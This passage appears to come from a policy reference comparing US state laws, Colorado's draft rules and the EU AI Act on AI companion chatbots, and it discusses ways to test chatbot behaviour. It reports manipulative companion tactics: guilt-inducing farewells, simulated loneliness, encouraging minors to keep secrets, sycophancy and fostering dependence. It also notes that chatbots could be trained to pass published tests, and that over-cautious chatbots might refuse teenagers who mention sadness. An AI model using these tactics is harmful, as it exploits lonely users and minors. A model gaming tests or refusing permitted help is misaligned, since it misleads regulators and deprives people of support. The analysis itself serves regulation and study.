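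The law that the Connecticut General Assembly enacted covers only systems that can sustain a relationship, so Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's, although Tobey and colleagues group it with the broad laws. Connecticut exempts narrow, single-purpose tools unless their main function is to discuss mental health. It also exempts a company that supplies a model to another business, unless that company alone decides how the product works. If Robin ran on an OpenAI model, the duties would fall on Robin's maker.

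### Four laws compared

California's and New York's laws are in force, and Colorado's and Connecticut's take effect on 1 January 2027. All four also require a crisis protocol, which is not in the table.

| | California | New York | Colorado | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that it is AI | If a reasonable person could be misled; known minors get a reminder every three hours | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | To all users, with stricter rules for minors | If a reasonable person would be misled; a constant notice, or one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors |
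| Engagement rewards | No rule | No rule | **Minors only:** no points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase use | **Minors only:** no optimising for engagement in ways that disregard the other protections |
| Manipulation and dependence | No rule | No rule | **Minors only:** reasonable measures against replies that simulate dependence or isolate the user | **Minors only:** measures against a list of techniques for prolonging conversations |

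An adult in any of these states can therefore expect a notice and a crisis referral, but the laws don't protect them from a companion that pleads with them to keep chatting. Connecticut also requires measures to stop companions from claiming to be human with any user. Colorado bars companies from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services.

Connecticut's list is the most specific. It includes excessive praise, encouraging a minor to keep things from a parent, and asking for a gift or purchase to maintain the relationship. It also covers simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor tries to end a conversation or delete the account. This closely matches the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in popular companion apps. But the tactic that kept people longest in their experiment, "Before you go, I want to say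 one more thing", expresses no distress, so the state would have to show that the company designed it to discourage the user from taking a break.

The list applies only to techniques "intended to extend interaction", and Colorado's rule on rewards similarly requires an intent to increase engagement. If a model learned from user ratings to plead with users, the company could say it did not intend this. That defence would be weaker if the company had seen the behaviour in test results and left the model unchanged.

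Some of the terms are also vague. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that Connecticut does not define "inappropriate emotional dependence", leaving companies to work out which interactions are harmless.

### The capability test that Connecticut dropped

Several descriptions of Connecticut's law report a much stricter rule. DLA Piper (2026) quoted a ban on providing companions to minors if "it is reasonably foreseeable that" the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including encouraging self-harm and offering mental health services. The Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) official analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes a similar test, and Tobey and colleagues were still reporting it in September.

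The enacted law has no such test. It allows a company to provide a companion to minors if the company has taken measures "that meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent those interactions.

This changes the law a great deal. A large language model can produce almost any text, so it is foreseeable that a general-purpose chatbot will eventually offer a 16-year-old something like counselling. A chatbot that did so only once in 100,000 conversations would still be capable of it. Read literally, the earlier test would have banned nearly every open-ended companion for minors, and better safeguards would have helped a company only if they made a failure unforeseeable.

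The enacted version allows occasional failures, but it is unclear which industry standards apply. A standard for excessive praise is harder to imagine than one for detecting suicidal messages. If companies write the standards themselves, they may set them low.

The rule on mental health services also depends on the maker's purpose. Connecticut defines these services to include counselling, peer support and anything else that would require a licence if a person provided it. A companion may offer them to minors only if the product "is designed to deliver mental health services". The developer must also follow clinical best practices and establish who is accountable for harm. The product must state at the start of each interaction that it is not a licensed professional, and the company may not market it as a substitute for one.

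Relying on this exception could get a company into trouble with the FDA. The act defines a mental health service as one that helps to "arrest, reverse, ameliorate or stabilize" a psychiatric disability, which is close to the federal definition of a device. If Robin's maker told Connecticut that it had designed Robin for this purpose, the FDA could use the statement as evidence of a medical intended use. The company could avoid this risk by keeping anything that resembles counselling away from minors, including those who have nobody else to ask for help.

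### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's attorney general did not have to write rules for the state's Chatbot Safety Act but thought they would clarify companies' obligations, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft that the Colorado Department of Law (2026) published on 11 August is the most detailed attempt among these states to define companion behaviour in terms a regulator can check.

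To decide whether a company designed a chatbot to simulate companionship, the department would consider whether users can give it a name, gender or backstory, and whether it remembers past conversations. It would also consider whether the company's training "prioritized, promoted, or failed to address" sycophantic behaviour, so doing nothing about sycophancy could count towards a finding that the company designed a companion.

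For dependence, the department would look at whether the company tests its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors. The tests should cover a chatbot that:

- suggests it is human
- claims to be in a romantic relationship with a minor
- encourages a minor to withdraw from trusted adults
- asks a minor to keep conversations secret
- presents itself as the only one who understands the minor
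- expresses loneliness, guilt or distress to keep the minor talking

The department would also consider whether safeguards still worked after a model update and how quickly the company fixed any weaknesses.

Other parts of the draft need more work. Its examples of "points or similar rewards" include login streaks, but the act restricts only rewards given at unpredictable intervals, and streaks are predictable. The notice for minors would have to be at least as large as the biggest text on the screen, and an audio version would have to be louder than the conversation. Companies would have to file their first annual report by 1 July 2027, but that report would have to cover all of calendar year 2027. This is presumably a drafting mistake, since half the year would remain.

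Colorado's draft would require a more informative annual report than the bare referral counts that other states require. Companies would also have to report the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that went to users at real risk, and explain how they identify cases their software missed.

For chatbots that pose as therapists, the Colorado Department of Law would consider whether a company has controls against profile names, such as "psychologist", that could mislead a reasonable user. The stated aim in its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) is to separate false representation from role-play. Emilie, the supposed psychiatrist in Pennsylvania's lawsuit, would be a good test of that distinction.

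The department's revised draft of 6 October kept the start date of 1 January 2027, and the rules were still in draft at its hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) reports for the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published, because that promise does not bind future decisions. Other business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and two other consumer groups pressed for stronger rules.

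### Manipulation of adults

The EU AI Act protects adults as well as minors. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

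Suppose Robin tells Dana that it will be lonely if she leaves, and she stays for another minute and a half. The message may well be manipulative, but losing that time is not significant harm. If months of such messages led her to stop seeing her friends and put off seeing a doctor, the harm could be significant, but the regulator would have to show that the messages caused it. A ban with these conditions seems better suited to extreme cases than to everyday pressure on users. One advantage over the state laws is that a technique can violate the ban because of its effect, without proof that the company wanted that effect.

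The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is still studying AI companions. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement, approve characters, and test for harm to children and teenagers. The study sets no rules for companions, and such studies can take years. The FTC began one on social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. It can sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices without waiting for a report.

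### Which behaviours can be measured

Some rules can be tied to what a chatbot does. De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative farewells in 200 replies from Flourish, so its true rate is probably below 1.5 per cent. PolyBuzz's rate was 59 per cent, give or take about seven points. A few hundred automated conversations could therefore show a regulator that PolyBuzz exceeds a 5 per cent limit and Flourish does not. Rarer failures take more testing. To be reasonably confident that a chatbot fails less than once in 10,000 conversations, a tester would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure, which is feasible only with simulated users.

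INTIMA, a 2025 test by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face, covers more kinds of behaviour. They listed 31 companionship behaviours, partly from Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots, and produced 368 messages that a user might send. A language model labels the chatbot's reply to each message as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. All four models tested reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

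Regulators have no obvious score to aim for. A reply that reinforces companionship may be what a lonely person needs at the time, and a chatbot that set a boundary in every reply would be useless as a companion. Scoring replies one at a time also misses what happens over months.

VERA-MH, a test from the mental health company Spring Health, is about suicide risk rather than companionship, but its makers did more to check the scoring. One language model plays a user at some level of risk and talks to the chatbot, and another scores the conversation using a guide for clinicians. In a 2026 validation study, licensed clinicians scored the same conversations. Their agreement with one another was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the automated scorer's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. These results suggest that software can apply clinicians' judgement at scale, at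 least where clinicians broadly agree on the right response.

They may agree less about companionship. The trained raters in the study by Sterna and colleagues could not agree well on how much emotional support a reply offered, and raters would probably have the same trouble applying a standard for "excessive praise". Agreement with clinicians also isn't evidence of harm. None of these three tests followed real users to see whether those with low-scoring chatbots ended up worse off.

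Kirk and colleagues' trial, which varied a chatbot's warmth, comes closer because it measured the effect on users. A regulator could commission a similar trial, giving users one of two versions with different test scores and checking on them some months later. Until someone does that, a farewell test can justify a rule against manipulative farewells, because manipulation is objectionable in itself, but not a claim that products that pass create less dependence. Dependence develops in the user over weeks and includes things like cancelled plans, which may never appear in the chat.

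### Four ways to redraw the line

Sneha Dave proposed to the FDA that it regulate all companions as medical devices. This would close the gap for products such as Robin, but the FDA would probably need new powers from Congress. It is also unclear what a maker would have to prove. A trial can show that software reduces depression, but there is no accepted measure of whether it is effective as a friend. The FDA would presumably have to stop requiring proof of benefit and assess only safety.

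Risk tiers would replace the single line between emotional support and treatment with several. The FDA's advisers called for a clear tiered framework, and Andy Molnar, who has worked in digital health policy, suggested labels that state intended use, evidence and limitations, with stricter requirements as risk rises. The difficulty is choosing what determines the tier. Tiers based on intended use would let makers move down a tier by changing their claims, as they can now. If tiers depended on how ill users are, the same product could belong in a different one by the end of a conversation.

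Andrew Trister, the chief medical and scientific officer of the health company Verily, proposed levels of autonomy modelled on the car industry's, which run from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Trister's levels would run from wellness coaching to fully autonomous triage and diagnostic support. He argued that regulators need this common language before they can agree on tests and standards. The scheme works well for clinical tasks because it shows when a clinician has stopped checking the software's decisions. It works less well for companionship, because when Robin tells Dana it missed her, it is fully autonomous but isn't replacing anything a clinician would have done.

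The fourth option is to set behaviour standards for every chatbot that people use for support. William Agnew and Desmond Ong urged the FDA to support stronger evaluation of general-purpose models used in this way. Whatever a maker calls its product, a regulator could require tests of how it responds to goodbyes, mistaken beliefs, worsening delusions and signs that a user may be suicidal. These standards could not replace trials, because a chatbot might pass every test without improving its users' depression.

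The table applies the proposals to the four products from the start of this reference. The placements are judgements, since none of the proposals specifies them.

| Product | Companions as devices | Risk tiers | Levels of autonomy | Behaviour standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Becomes a device | Probably a middle tier: intimate, open-ended and unsupervised | Hard to place, because it performs no defined clinical task | All the tests |
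| ChatGPT | A device only if the rule covers use as well as design | Changes with the conversation | High if it diagnoses a user by itself, low if it drafts notes for a clinician | All the tests, at least in emotional conversations |
| Wysa | Unclear, because it offers exercises more than a relationship | Low to middle | Low, as wellness coaching | All the tests, though farewells matter less |
| Rejoyn | Already a device | High for its patients' illness, low for its fixed content | Low, because a clinician prescribes it and the lessons are fixed | Little to test, because it is not a chatbot |

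Only behaviour standards clearly cover ChatGPT, which matters because most people who seek emotional support from AI use general-purpose products. The industry group NetChoice argues that Colorado's act is mainly about companion-style services and that the rules should exclude general-purpose productivity tools. This would spare companies some pointless compliance work on spreadsheets and code, but if the exclusion covered all of ChatGPT, it would also leave out the product many of these users rely on.

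### Objections to regulating behaviour

Model updates are the most practical problem. Diana Zuckerman told the FDA's advisers that it is nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly. Nicholas Jacobson suggested that companies run the tests continually while the FDA audits how they do it. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT wanted companies to give independent researchers, clinicians and patients the technical access to run their own simulated crises. Updates are less of a problem for behaviour tests than for clinical trials, because a company can rerun the tests.

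Companies could also train their chatbots to pass the tests. If regulators published the exact farewell messages they used, a developer could fix the replies to those messages and little else. Keeping the test messages secret and changing them often would help. Checking samples of real conversations would too, although it raises privacy concerns. Colorado's draft lets companies design their own scenarios, so a company could choose easy ones. The state can demand the records behind the annual report, but they may not show which harder tests the company never ran.

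Strict rules may also block help. A cautious company might respond to Connecticut's restrictions on mental health services by ending every conversation in which a teenager mentions sadness, or by excluding minors altogether. Connecticut's law penalises only harmful replies, but a standard could reduce this risk by penalising unnecessary refusals too. Sterna and colleagues already treat premature medicalisation as a failure, so scoring both kinds of mistake is possible.

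Small companies would bear a larger share of the cost. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, and a firm with ten employees can't easily follow them all. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warns that Colorado's draft creates more work than the statutes suggest. The draft sorts companies into five sizes by monthly users but requires the same annual report from all of them. Companies could submit a similar report written for another state, with an appendix for anything missing. A free public test that several states recognised would help more. It would cost far less than the clinical trials and long reviews that small companies complained about to the FDA, though companies would still have to fix any problems the test revealed.

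Free speech may be the hardest objection to overcome in the United States. A rule against "excessively praising" a user restricts what a chatbot can express, so it could face the same kind of First Amendment challenge as a ban on AI therapy. Courts have already blocked related laws on social media, including a default time limit for minors in Virginia and health warnings in Colorado, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. States can reply that they are regulating the design of a commercial product and that children need extra protection. The argument about children does not apply to adults, which may be one reason legislators have mostly limited these duties to minors. A rule for adults would probably have a better chance of surviving a challenge if it covered only narrow, measurable conduct, such as pressuring someone who has just said goodbye.
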